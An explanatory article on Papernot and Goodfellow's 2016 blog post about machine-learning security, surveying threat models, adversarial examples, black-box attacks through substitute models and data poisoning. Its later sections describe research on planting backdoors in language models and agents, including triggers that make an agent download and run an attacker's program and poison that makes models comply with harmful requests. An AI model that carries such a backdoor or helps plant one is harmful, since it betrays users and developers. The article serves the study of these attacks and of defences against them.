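# Papernot and Goodfellow's blog post "Breaking things is easy" (2016)

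## What the post argues and the security terms it uses

*Breaking things is easy* is a blog post about the security of machine learning, in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Nicolas Papernot and Ian Goodfellow published it on 16 December 2016 as the first entry on their cleverhans blog. Goodfellow was then a research scientist at the AI laboratory OpenAI, and Papernot held a Google PhD fellowship in security at Pennsylvania State University. They argue that machine learning had come to work well on ordinary inputs, but that even an unsophisticated attacker could still make most machine learning systems fail. The post introduces newcomers to results that they and others had already published, and it reports no new experiments.

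Goodfellow and Papernot meant the blog for ideas "not yet concrete enough for traditional academic publishing", and for news about cleverhans, a free software library they had built. The library measures how vulnerable a model is to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed by an attacker to make a trained model err. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, point out that a good score under attack is ambiguous, because the model may be robust or the attack may have been weak. If everyone runs the same attack code and reports the version and settings, readers can at least compare scores, which was the library's main use. The report also claims that a high score then assures researchers of a robust model, but this goes too far, since a real attacker may use a method that the library lacks. Development has since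 slowed or stopped. In 2026, the *CleverHans* page on the software index ecosyste.ms listed 4.0.0 as the latest release and dated the last change to almost two years earlier.

The library is named after Clever Hans, a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century and seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. Hans stopped answering correctly when he could not see people's faces. Similarly, a model may score very well on test questions that resemble its training examples without having learned the underlying task. The comparison comes from a talk by Bob Sturm.

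### Models, parameters, loss and gradients

Papernot and Goodfellow use a few technical terms without explaining them. A *model* is a mathematical function that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output h(x), such as a probability for each possible label. Its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the function. During training, an algorithm adjusts them on examples that come with a correct answer y. A *loss function* ℓ scores each output by how far it lies from that answer, and the algorithm looks for parameters that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

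(1/n) × [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(h(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

After training, the parameters usually stay fixed and the model computes outputs for new inputs. This second phase is inference.

A *gradient* lists how fast, and in which direction, a result changes as each number it depends on changes. Training algorithms repeatedly compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute how the output changes with the input. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), by Papernot, Goodfellow and four co-authors, describes this procedure for a picture of an airplane. The attacker finds the direction of change that raises the probability of "cat" and alters the picture slightly in that direction.

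Suppose a toy spam filter adds 0.5 to a message's score for each "free" and subtracts 0.2 for each use of the recipient's name. Its parameters are 0.5 and −0.2. It blocks any message that scores above 0.5, so it blocks one with two "free"s, which scores 1.0. The gradient of the score with respect to the two word counts is (0.5, −0.2). A spammer who knows the gradient can tell that adding the name lowers the score. Using the name three times lowers it to 0.4, and the filter lets the message through with the sales pitch unchanged.

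### The argument

Papernot and Goodfellow begin by recalling that, until a few years earlier, machine learning did so badly at recognising objects or translating text that a wrong answer was unremarkable. Goodfellow similarly told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that until very recently it had made little sense to study how to trick a neural network, the kind of layered model behind most of the recent progress. By late 2016, Papernot and Goodfellow write, machine learning algorithms "can outperform humans" on naturally occurring inputs. They cite no source for this. Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley that October, had claimed only that neural networks matched human performance at certain tasks, such as recognising faces and reading addresses. The rest of the post's argument doesn't depend on the difference. The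 lecture's conclusions also included the lines "Attacking is easy" and "Defending is difficult", which are close to the title of the post, published two months later.

Papernot and Goodfellow then define a secure system as one that people can depend on and that is guaranteed to behave as expected. No guarantee holds against every conceivable opponent, so security engineers first state a *threat model*, meaning their assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Papernot and Goodfellow observe that most machine learning had a very weak threat model, in which there was no opponent and designers had only nature to contend with.

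A survey from the month before, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), explains more clearly why this matters. Learning theory guarantees a low average loss if new inputs come from the same probability distribution as the training data, but an average reveals little about rare inputs. A model could score 100 per cent on its tests and still be wrong throughout a region of inputs that practically never occur by chance, and an attacker can search that region deliberately. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives a more everyday example. An insurer's model sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. Given the records of someone whose problem is nearsightedness, it still has to output one of those three labels, because nothing checks whether the input belongs in any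 of them.

Papernot and Goodfellow distinguish attacks by when they happen and what access the attacker has. An attacker may act at training time, while the model learns from data, or at inference time, when the trained model makes predictions. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model's architecture and parameters, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and see the model's outputs.

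An attacker aims to break one of three properties: confidentiality, integrity or availability, which security specialists abbreviate to CIA. *Confidentiality* means that a system leaks nothing to people without a right to it. Papernot and Goodfellow prefer to think of this as privacy. In their example, researchers train a diagnostic model on patients' medical records and publish it for doctors to use, and nobody who examines the model should be able to recover the records. *Integrity* means that nobody has tampered with the outputs. Spammers attack it when they word a message so that a filter passes it as legitimate. *Availability* means that the system stays usable. An attacker could break it by putting an extremely confusing object beside the road, so that a self-driving car goes into a failsafe mode and pulls over. Goodfellow's lecture had included the same attack and two more harmful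 ones, in which the car's software classifies an adversarial input as open road and the car injures its passengers or other people.

Papernot and Goodfellow concede that all of this is hypothetical so far, but this was no longer true of spam. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) had already described disguised wording as a typical real-world attack on working filters. The post then turns to attacks that researchers had demonstrated. Papernot and Goodfellow class corrupting the training data and altering the inputs of a finished model as attacks on integrity, and recovering private facts about the training data from the model's answers as an attack on privacy. They offer no demonstration of an attack on availability, only the example of the car at the roadside.

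Papernot and Goodfellow close by acknowledging that in December 2016 researchers knew many ways of attacking models and "very few ways of defending" them. They hoped for more effective defences by December 2017. The library's maintainers wrote in the 2018 text of its technical report that they still knew of no completely effective defence against adversarial examples.

### Where the scheme came from

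Papernot and Goodfellow took the scheme from the November 2016 survey, which Papernot had written with Patrick McDaniel, Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman, but left out two qualifications. Papernot and colleagues had listed privacy beside confidentiality as a fourth property, to separate the people in the training data from the model itself, whose parameters may be valuable property (a financial firm's trading model, for instance). The post reduces confidentiality to privacy. An attacker may still copy a model as a step towards fooling it, but the post does not count the theft as a harm in itself. In the survey, Papernot and colleagues also considered availability ill defined for a model in isolation. Unlike a car or a motorway, a mathematical function cannot become unavailable in any obvious sense. That may be why the post's only example of availability is a whole vehicle.

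The post's underlying questions are a decade older. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) considered intrusion detectors, programs that watch network traffic for break-ins, and sorted attacks along three axes. A *causative* attack influences the training data, whereas an *exploratory* one probes the learner for weaknesses without affecting training. An attack can damage integrity or availability, and it can target one particular item or anything that happens to work. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) combined these choices into eight classes and illustrated them with spam. Its "shifty spammer" rewords a message to get it past a filter, and its "rogue filter" blocks honest mail because an attacker has mis-trained it. Neither paper's classification included privacy, which Huang and colleagues added in 2011.

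The remark that machine learning had assumed no opponent is fair for the mainstream of the field, but researchers working on spam and network intrusion had assumed one for at least ten years.

For Barreno and colleagues, an integrity attack gets hostile input accepted as harmless, and an availability attack usually gets harmless input blocked. These definitions suit a filter that sorts input into hostile and harmless, but they don't clearly apply to an image classifier that labels a panda as a gibbon, since neither label means "hostile". Papernot and Goodfellow define integrity more broadly, as the property an attacker violates by making predictions differ from the intended ones. By that definition, the rogue filter is an integrity attack, although the people who named it classed it as an availability attack.

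### The NIST taxonomy

The closest thing to an official version of the scheme comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (March 2025), is the latest finished edition. They counted more than 11,354 references on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

| | When the attacker acts | What the attacker violates | Access and knowledge |
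|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | During training (causative) or without affecting it (exploratory) | Integrity, availability | Learning algorithm presumed public |
| Huang and colleagues, 2011 | The same | Integrity, availability, privacy | Varies with the application |
| Papernot and Goodfellow, 2016 | Learning phase or inference phase | Confidentiality (as privacy), integrity, availability | Model internals, or only inputs and outputs |
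| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Training stage or deployment stage | Availability, integrity, privacy; for generative AI also misuse | White-box, gray-box or black-box, plus a list of capabilities |

The basic threat model had hardly changed, and by 2018 Papernot was already calling it "classic". Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" as the top-level term, as the post in effect does, but they extend it to theft of the model as well as leaks about the training data. They also distinguish more kinds of attacker access. An attacker targeting a predictive system (one that classifies or estimates) may control some training data, the labels, the inputs at deployment, the model's parameters or the source code, or may only be able to send queries.

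The two schemes classify one of the post's examples differently. Papernot and Goodfellow present the poisoning of support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, as an attack on integrity. Vassilev and colleagues list data poisoning of the same kind of model under availability. They reserve integrity for attacks that steer predictions towards the attacker's objective, and they treat an attack that makes a model worse overall as an availability attack because it disrupts the service for everyone. Readers who move between the two documents should check what the attacker did before relying on the label.

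The two-phase division also fits some newer attacks poorly. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behaviour during training and later sets it off by putting a trigger in the input, which requires access in both phases. Generative systems, which produce text or images, complicate the division further. A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide commands in a web page or document that the system will later retrieve, without touching the model or typing a query.

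Guarantees are the hardest part of the post's definition of security to meet. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, and that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, open for comment until 18 December, that concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions as well as produce answers. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the earlier edition used "AI". It still classifies attacks by their stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

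### Security and AI safety

Papernot and Goodfellow never mention AI safety in the post. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, including unintended harm. The 2016 survey excluded AI's effects on the safety of societies from its scope and referred readers to a review by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Reading the post as a contribution to AI safety relies on a connection that Papernot and Goodfellow made later.

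Within about ten weeks of the post, Papernot and Goodfellow connected adversarial examples to AI safety in a joint article, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*. OpenAI's page dates the article 24 February 2017, although a link to it on the discussion site LessWrong (ike, 2017) is a week older. They and their co-authors call adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers can work on in the short term. They write that people who think about safety usually have in mind learning agents far more intelligent than humans, and wonder how to make such agents behave as their designers intended. Adversarial examples show that simple present-day algorithms already behave in unintended ways. Their evidence covers game-playing agents as well as image classifiers. For example, a barely perceptible change to the screen can make a trained agent move its Pong paddle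 down when it should go up.

The argument shows that a system can perform well on average and still behave badly on unusual inputs, so a designer of very capable agents has reason to worry whether or not anyone is attacking. But a defence against doctored images might do little for an agent that pursues the wrong goal on ordinary inputs. OpenAI claimed only that the examples "give us some traction".

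Safety organisations also took up the subject. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, Krakovna (2017) reported on that year's attack papers for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology. She worried about driverless cars failing to recognise pedestrians. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later published a brief on adversarial examples in a series on key concepts in AI safety.

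With generative AI, the two fields share a more direct problem, because some attacks target the safety measures themselves. Vassilev and colleagues still exclude failures that involve no adversary, so their taxonomy leaves out much of safety research. But their category of misuse covers people who get around the restrictions a developer has put on a model to prevent harm. One example is *jailbreaking* a chatbot, which means wording a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse.

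## Corrupting the training data

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Papernot and Goodfellow introduce it with a detective story. Professor Moriarty wants to frame Sherlock Holmes, so he has an unsuspected accomplice give Holmes a pair of ornate boots. Holmes wears them around the policemen he assists, and they learn to associate the boots with him. Moriarty then commits a crime in an identical pair, leaving tracks that make the police suspect Holmes.

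The policemen represent the model. They judge every other case as well as before and go wrong only when they see those bootprints, so the scheme is a backdoor attack with the boots as its trigger. The only poisoning experiment that the post cites, from Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), used no trigger and was meant to raise a classifier's error rate in general. Defenders will see a general rise in errors in ordinary testing, but they will miss a backdoor unless their tests happen to include the trigger.

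### One bad example in a hundred

A support vector machine sorts inputs into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. It gives each input x a score f(x), and the sign of the score decides the class. In the simplest version f(x) = w·x + b, where the weights w and the offset b are the parameters, so the boundary between the classes is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. The loss on each example is the *hinge loss*:

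max(0, 1 − y × f(x))

A positive example with a score of 1 or more costs nothing. One with a score of 0.4 costs 0.6, and one on the wrong side of the boundary with a score of −2 costs 3. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of the hinge losses)

where the first term favours a wide gap between the two classes and the constant C sets how heavily errors count. Examples well clear of the boundary have no effect on where it ends up. Only those close to it or on the wrong side do (the "support vectors"), so one badly placed example can move it a long way.

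The attack nests one optimisation problem inside another, because the learner's solution changes whenever the attacker moves the poison point x_c. The learner picks the parameters that minimise the training loss on the clean examples and x_c, whose label is fixed. The attacker picks x_c to maximise L(x_c), the resulting model's total hinge loss on a separate set of clean examples.

Biggio and colleagues start with a copy of a real example and switch its label. They compute the gradient of L with respect to the point's position, move the point a small step in the direction that raises L, retrain the model, and repeat until L barely rises. They tested this on classifiers trained on 100 images of handwritten digits to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. In their example runs, a single poison point raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The lower figures were measured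 with the mislabelled copy already in the training data at its starting position, so the whole rise came from moving it.

The training set was so small that one point made up about 1 per cent of it, and the results varied a good deal between runs. The attacker also knows the entire training set, which Biggio and colleagues concede is generally unrealistic. They present the attack as a worst case and suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

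Papernot and Goodfellow overstate this result when they write that the convexity of the loss function lets the attacker "find exactly the set of points" that will do the most harm. Convexity helps the learner, because a convex function has no separate valleys and an algorithm that keeps going downhill will reach the lowest value. The attacker's objective, L(x_c), is non-convex and can have many peaks, so an attacker who climbs from one starting point may stop at a lower one. Biggio and colleagues claim only that their method reliably finds "good local maxima". They also insert new points, whereas the post describes perturbing existing ones. They explain that attackers can seldom reach a stored database but can often supply new data to it.

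Convexity helps the attacker indirectly. The learner's optimum satisfies a known set of equations, so the attacker can work out how the optimum will shift when the poison point moves slightly. The attacker still has to search for a good point.

### Poisoning deep networks

In their December 2016 post, Papernot and Goodfellow called finding effective poisoning points an open problem for deep neural networks, whose training is not convex. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, explain why the problem was hard. Earlier attacks relied on the gradient of the training loss being zero at the end of training, but engineers usually stop training a deep network before that point. The standard calculation also involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which means some 200 billion entries for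 the network they attacked, with its roughly 450,000 parameters. Approximations avoid building the matrix, but they still require very precise training.

Their alternative, published eight months after the post, doesn't require training to reach an optimum. The attacker runs training for a limited number of steps, then goes back through them in reverse, adding up how a small change to the poison point would have affected each one. The attacker recomputes each earlier state from the one after it, so there is no need to store them all.

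On a spam-filtering task, this raised the error of a small neural network with ten hidden units to as much as 25 per cent when the attacker controlled 15 per cent of the training data. But when Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poison points to 1,000 digit images, the deep network's error rose only slightly, by an amount they did not consider significant. Under the same conditions, the error of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, rose from 2 to 4.3 per cent. So by August 2017, researchers could compute poison for a deep network but had little evidence that it did much harm.

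Attacks with narrower aims worked better against neural networks. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that controls how a network classifies one chosen input without lowering its overall performance. The attacker does not need to control the labels. This is closer to Moriarty's scheme, in which the policemen observe nothing false, because Holmes really did wear the boots.

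### Two hundred and fifty documents

Large language models gave attackers a new way to corrupt training data. In *pretraining*, the first and longest phase of training, these models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous collections of text, mostly from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text, so larger models, which train on more text, would be harder to poison.

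Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all at the two smallest sizes, trained on half or twice that amount. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor.

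The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent, the share used in earlier work, would have had to plant 260 million tokens.

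Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter, later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, comply with harmful requests. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

It is less clear how long such a backdoor lasts. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model goes through, so they did not demonstrate a complete attack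 on a finished product.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through public comment sections on websites. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated posting could do. The estimate relies on one published filtering system, and Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, where defences against bots might have blocked the comments.

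### Does size protect a model?

Size made almost no difference in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Two studies from 2026 found that it does matter, but they found opposite effects.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, then turned each into an agent using only clean data. The poison was meant to create a backdoor, so that a trigger string would make the agent download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary string that could occur in a user's own request, the agents did so on 13, 52 and 93 per cent of test prompts, from the smallest model to the largest. When it was a rare string that the attacker had to plant in material the agent reads, the figures were 2, 4 and 10.5 per cent. Models trained without poison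 never ran the program, and the poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

These percentages make the attack look somewhat more effective than it is, since Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the agent misbehaves in at least one of 32 attempts, reasoning that a real attacker gets many tries. The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1 per cent of the data), far more than 250. In a single run with the rare trigger, cutting this to 2,500 lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 20 to 1.4 per cent. A few hundred documents may be enough to produce gibberish, but a harmful action that has to survive later training seems to need many more.

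Graf and colleagues planted a milder behaviour, a preference for one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. Their models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1 per cent of tokens poisoned, pretraining shifted the models' preferences by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. Clean fine-tuning then removed more of the shift from the larger models. The smallest model kept 7.4 of 18.6 points (about 40 per cent), and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0 (about 14 per cent). At the lowest poison rate, 0.001 per cent, the remaining shift was only a few points at any size and followed no steady trend.

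| Study | Model sizes | Poison as size grew | Planted behaviour | Effect as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Same number of documents, falling share | Gibberish after a trigger | About the same, before fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Same number and same share | Harmful command after a trigger | Stronger, after fine-tuning |
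| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Rising number, same share | Company preference, no trigger | About the same before fine-tuning, weaker after (at 0.1 per cent) |

The amount of poisoned data does not explain the disagreement. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more data at a fixed poison rate, so their largest model got about 20 times as much poisoned data as their smallest. If the number of poisoned examples determines the effect, the largest model should have kept more of it than the smallest.

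The trigger is a more likely explanation. Clean fine-tuning data almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to respond differently to it. A preference between two companies can affect any conversation on the subject, so general training in how to answer questions may gradually remove it. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain rare associations through later training. This fits their own results, but it fits those of Graf and colleagues only if the trigger matters.

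Other differences make the two studies hard to compare. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, or about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest, so their trend combines the effect of size with the effect of less training per parameter. The model sizes in the two studies overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. One team also counted harmful actions over repeated attempts, while the other compared the probabilities of two answers. Planting both kinds of poison in the same set of models would be a fairer test. Until someone does that, it is safer to assume that size does not reliably protect against backdoors, and that the results of Graf and colleagues apply to opinions that need no trigger, in fairly small models.

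### General damage

Biggio and colleagues had wanted to make a model worse across the board, and Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, return to that question for language models. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing gibberish or unexpected switches of language, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, against matching models trained without poison. With ε as the poisoned fraction of the training tokens, the results roughly followed a power law:

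Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a sets how quickly the damage falls as poison becomes rarer. If a is 1, a tenth as much poison does a tenth as much damage, and if a is 2, it does a hundredth as much.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. A small amount of poison moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, a small move raises it by an amount proportional to the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove this for any training objective that varies smoothly enough with ε, but their fitted exponents were not whole numbers. They propose that much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, and that there is a trade-off between learning from those examples and resisting the poison. They show that this trade-off produces fractional exponents in a simplified regression problem, but acknowledge that applying the explanation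 to real language models requires further assumptions.

Both C and a increased with model size. Larger models may be more fragile at high poison rates, but a larger exponent means that the damage shrinks faster as the poison gets rarer, so at low enough rates larger models could be less fragile than smaller ones. Halder and colleagues deliberately used more poison than the backdoor studies did, so their curves are weak evidence about an attack with a few hundred documents.

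### Defences tested in 2026

The most obvious defence is to remove the poison before training. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, standard filters hardly distinguished poisoned pages from ordinary ones, keeping 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments and 7.2 per cent of pages with ordinary comments. Having another model rewrite the text worked better against some attacks. It removed the signal from gibberish attacks like the one Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies kept their meaning.

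Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave data-level defences a harder test in *Phantom Transfer*. They poisoned fine-tuning data to make models favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, using examples that seemed only to teach short answers. None of the 11 defences they tried reliably stopped the attack. In one, a language model screened the data after being told how the attack worked and what its target was. In another, a model paraphrased every answer in the dataset. The same checks did catch more conventional attacks.

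In most of these experiments, however, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so the attacker effectively supplied all of the fine-tuning data. Draganov and colleagues also found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for backdoors. Because the percentage matters in this attack, a developer who draws on many independent sources could dilute it.

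Inspecting the trained models was more promising. Draganov and colleagues questioned the models directly and had automated auditors interrogate them, which sometimes revealed the tampering. These audits did less well when a model showed the fondness only after receiving a password.

A developer can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, an agent has to issue the harmful command before it can do damage, so Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what agents may run and asking a person to confirm risky operations. They did not test either measure against their own backdoor.

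## Changing the inputs of a trained model

An attacker who can't access the training data can instead alter the inputs to the trained model. Papernot and Goodfellow illustrate this with two pictures that a person can't tell apart. A model labels the first a panda and the second a gibbon. The only difference is a faint pattern of noise that an attacker calculated and added to the second.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Goodfellow was one of the co-authors and, as Goodfellow (2018) recalled in a lecture, coined the name "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. The team looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network f output a wrong label l of their choice:

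minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

The norm ‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel). For every image and network they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, about half the digits still got the right label. Calculated changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

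### Why tiny changes are enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Szegedy and colleagues had previously thought nearly the opposite, that a network's output must jump as its input changes.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by

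ε × m × n

The total effect of the changes grows with the number of inputs, even though the limit on each change, ε, stays the same. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1. If the average weight size is 0.05 and ε is 0.25, the score moves by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. In logistic regression, a shift from 4.9 to −4.9 lowers the predicted probability from 99.3 per cent to 0.7 per cent. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.35. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, so even much smaller changes to each can add up to a large effect.

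In a neural network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues call their attack the *fast gradient sign method*:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ ℓ(h(x), y))

Here "sign" replaces each number in the gradient, ∇ₓ, with +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. The attack takes a single step. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent for a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

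The same attack made a neural network misread 89.4 per cent of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. The attack treats the network as if it were linear, so its success is good evidence for the explanation, at least for small changes.

The post incorrectly describes the noise added to the panda image. Papernot and Goodfellow write that the attacker computes the perturbation to "minimize a specific norm" while increasing the model's error. That is roughly the method of Szegedy and colleagues, who looked for the smallest change that works. The panda comes from the 2014 paper, in which the attacker sets a size limit in advance and increases the error as much as possible within it. The difference matters for interpreting later results because researchers usually test defences at a fixed limit, and a defence that scores well at one limit may fail against slightly larger changes.

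### Attacking a model through a copy

Both methods need the model's gradient, so the attacker must have white-box access. Papernot and Goodfellow consider a black-box attacker more realistic. Such an attacker can exploit *transferability*, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool others.

Szegedy and colleagues had already observed this between networks with different designs and different training images. Among their digit networks with hidden layers, only 2 to 20 per cent of the examples made for one network fooled another, probably because they had used the smallest changes that fooled the first. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) used larger changes and five kinds of model. Examples made for logistic regression fooled a support vector machine 91 per cent of the time and a decision tree 87 per cent. The deep network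 was the hardest to fool, misclassifying at most 38 per cent of any set. A majority vote of all five models was still wrong on up to 44 per cent of the examples.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transferability to attack models they could not inspect. The attacker queries the target, trains a *substitute model* on its outputs, and designs adversarial examples using the substitute's gradient, which is available. The team found that the gradients of the two models tend to point in similar directions, which helps explain why many of these examples also fool the target.

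The substitute doesn't have to be very good at the task. One that read only 81 per cent of ordinary digits correctly produced examples that fooled a model hosted by MetaMind, an online machine learning service, 84.24 per cent of the time. The researchers started with 150 MNIST images in that test, and when they started instead with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, the rate was still 78.72 per cent. After only 800 queries each, they fooled models hosted by Amazon 96.19 per cent of the time and by Google 88.94 per cent of the time.

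The researchers had trained all three models through their own accounts, on MNIST digits, so these were not attacks on the companies' own products. They changed pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Amazon's model also turned out to be a form of logistic regression, which should be especially vulnerable according to the linear argument. But the experiments showed that keeping a model's parameters secret gives little protection if anyone can query it.

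### The hope for December 2017

Papernot and Goodfellow hoped for more effective defences within a year. One of the two leading candidates was *adversarial training*, training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues generated new examples throughout training and gave them the same weight as clean images. The error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86 per cent or more.

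In February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot published a sequel, *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, which explains why this was not enough. A model trained on one-step examples usually resists new examples of the same kind, but an *iterative* attack, which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, usually still fools it. They compare this to whack-a-mole, because a defence closes some holes and leaves others open.

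Papernot and Goodfellow also describe a failed strategy called *gradient masking*. Suppose a classifier outputs only "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the picture no longer affects the output, so the attacker can't tell how to alter the picture. However, the model still misclassifies every picture it did before, and the attacker can find those pictures using a substitute model that has a useful gradient. They found that adversarial training works partly by accidentally masking the gradient. So does the other leading candidate, *defensive distillation*, which trains a second model to reproduce the probabilities that a first model outputs. This smooths the second model's responses.

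In the black-box experiments, Papernot and colleagues trained a digit model on images altered by one-step changes of size 0.15, then attacked it with changes of size 0.3. Attacks computed on the model itself succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and attacks computed on a substitute succeeded 39 per cent of the time. An attacker using a substitute knows less about the model and should not do better, so the 10 per cent figure made the model look safer than it was. When they trained on changes of size 0.3, both success rates fell to about 1 per cent, which suggests that training on larger changes gave some real protection.

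Goodfellow and Papernot give two reasons why defence is harder than attack. Finding an adversarial example is a non-convex optimisation problem, and no theory describes its solutions well enough to prove that a defence has ruled them out. A model also has to respond well to every possible input, although it meets only a tiny fraction of them in normal use. They contrast this with cryptography and with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one training record can affect the result, whatever the attacker knows. They leave open whether a comparable defence against adversarial examples can exist.

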